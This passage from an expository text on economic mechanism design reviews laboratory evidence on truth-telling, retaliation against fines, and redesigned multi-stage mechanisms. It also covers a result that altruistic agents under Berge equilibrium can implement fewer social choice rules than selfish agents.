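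The general mechanism tolerates only one dissenter, which becomes more demanding as the group grows. If each agent independently tells the truth nine times in ten, the probability that at most one lies is 97 per cent in a group of three, 74 per cent in a group of ten, and 0.03 per cent in a group of a hundred. This argument for small groups does not depend on how well the members know each other. However, Cabrales and colleagues suggest that cautious people who want to stay out of the integer game may see the truth as the obvious way to agree, whatever the size of the group.

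The experiment also bears on whether people have a taste for honesty. If the player due his last choice assumed that the happiest player would be truthful, he could never earn more by telling the truth than by naming another colour, and he could earn less. Players in this position still told the truth 23 per cent of the time. Cabrales and colleagues can match the observed choices by assuming that players are mildly risk-averse and value telling the truth at about 190 pesetas. That is much stronger than the faint preference for honesty that matters only when nothing else is at stake. They admit that the explanation is ad hoc. Some of the players who told the truth may have been confused, since only 34 of the 60 named their own favourite outcome in all ten rounds.

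Other mechanisms did worse. Cabrales and his co-authors mention a 2001 experiment by Katok and others in which players rarely reached the predicted outcomes of two mechanisms, one by Abreu and Matsushima and the other by Glazer and Perry.

### Fines that provoke revenge

Multi-stage mechanisms rely on a buyer believing that a seller will challenge his lie. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2014) tested such a mechanism, due to Moore and Repullo, on buyers and sellers in a laboratory. Even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth, a substantial number of buyers lied because they doubted that their partners would act rationally. The paper also tested the mechanism on traders who were slightly unsure of the value. A later version, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect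 Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2015), gave some traders signals that were right 95 or 90 per cent of the time.

The buyers' doubts had some basis. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines lead people to retaliate even against a justified challenge. In Hart and Moore's example, retaliation costs the buyer little. A buyer who is challenged after claiming that a good worth 14 is worth 10 ends with −1 if he buys, and the seller ends with 15. If he refuses, both end with −2. Refusing therefore costs him 1 and her 17, so he will refuse if he is willing to give up six pence to take a pound from her.

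Accepting the lie gives the seller 10 for certain, while challenging it gives her 15, or −2 if the buyer retaliates. She should accept if she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5/17, or about 29 per cent. Anger at the lie is unlikely to change her mind. If she expects retaliation, a challenge lowers her payoff by 12 and his by only 6, so she would have to value each unit of his loss at 2 units of her own payoff. A buyer with no taste for revenge gains by lying whenever he thinks the chance of a challenge is below 80 per cent.

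The *Online Appendix* to the paper models revenge by letting an aggrieved player subtract a multiple of the other's payoff from his own. A player is aggrieved if he stands to get less than the rule promised. The appendix proves that for any mechanism of this type and any price that varies with the good's value, there is a distribution of attitudes to revenge, the same for buyers and sellers, under which some buyers always lie. In an earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) found that parties were reluctant to start arbitration and that most of them opted out of the mechanism when they could.

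Two redesigned mechanisms did better in the laboratory. Fehr and his co-authors built one in which the seller feels aggrieved exactly when she ought to challenge, and report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) has the parties report simultaneously in the first of two stages. Its solution concept assumes only that players initially believe one another rational, and does not restrict what they believe after a surprise. Subjects mostly told the truth under both complete and slightly incomplete information, invested efficiently, and chose to use the mechanism when given the option. The mechanism is also robust in theory to small amounts of incomplete information, though presumably not to every kind, because the earlier impossibility result still applies to rules that are not monotonic.

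All these experiments show how hard it is to create complete information even in a laboratory. An experimenter can tell people what their partners stand to earn, but not how much their partners enjoy honesty or revenge. The theory requires the agents to know that too, because it affects how their partners rank the outcomes.

### Agents who care about one another

Partners who know each other well may know these things, but they may also care about each other, and mechanisms designed for selfish people can then fail. Maskin and Sjostrom's mechanism for two people dividing goods is an example. In Serrano's market, the second consumer is supposed to expose a false report by asking for (7, 5) instead of (6, 6). He gains one unit of one good, gives up one of the other, and leaves the first consumer with nothing. Someone with even modest concern for the first consumer would let the false report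 stand.

Affection can also stop the theorem for three or more agents from applying. In an economic environment, no veto power holds trivially because no two people rank the same outcome top. But if two of three siblings most want the third, who is ill, to have the whole estate, they share a top outcome, and no veto power requires the rule to recommend it.

If the designer knows that affection may shape people's rankings, she can add those rankings to her list of states and test the rule again, although a longer list makes monotonicity harder to satisfy. In work on partial implementation, concern for others has mostly helped. Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer showed in 2016 that a designer can implement efficient outcomes among people who repay kindness if the weight they put on doing so is commonly known.

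Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, study people who play altruistically but whose rankings of the outcomes stay the same. They replace Nash equilibrium with *Berge equilibrium*, in which no agent would be better off if the others changed their messages, even jointly. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, both cooperate in the Berge equilibrium.

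Savva and his co-authors prove that when every strict ranking is possible, any weakly Pareto optimal rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however many agents there are. For Nash equilibrium, the same result holds only with two agents.

Maskin's *king-maker rule* illustrates the difficulty. Agent 1 names one of the others as king, and the king picks the outcome, so the rule recommends the favourite of every agent except agent 1. Selfish agents implement it by playing exactly this game. Now suppose there are three agents with these rankings:

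| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | b |
| c | b | c |
| b | c | a |

The rule selects both a and b, so a mechanism for altruists needs one Berge equilibrium that produces a and another that produces b. Suppose agents 1 and 2 send their messages from the equilibrium for b, and agent 3 sends his from the equilibrium for a.

- Agent 1's message comes from an equilibrium in which the others could not get her anything better than b. She ranks b last, so the outcome must be b.
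- Agent 3's message comes from an equilibrium in which the others could not get him anything better than a. He ranks a last, so the outcome must be a.

No outcome satisfies both conditions, so no mechanism works. The designer can identify a lone dissenter among selfish agents and respond to him, but with Berge altruists everyone else may change their messages for one person's sake, so the designer cannot tell from conflicting messages who has deviated.

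Savva and colleagues also prove that selfish agents can implement every rule that these altruists can. With three or more agents, selfish agents can implement some rules that the altruists cannot, such as the weak Pareto rule and the king-maker rule. Savva and colleagues call this difference an "altruism tax". We can learn little about ordinary friends from this result, because Berge equilibrium makes the extreme assumption that nobody gives any weight to his own interest in choosing a message. The result also depends on which preferences are allowed. In a marriage market where everyone would rather have any partner than stay single, Berge altruists can implement the set of stable matchings, which are those that no two people would abandon to be with each other.

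With two agents there is no tax. Each agent has only one opponent, so the designer can take a mechanism that works for selfish agents and swap their roles, so that each sends the messages the other would have sent. An agent who chooses for his partner's benefit then faces the same choices his partner would have faced when choosing for himself, and the outcomes are the same.
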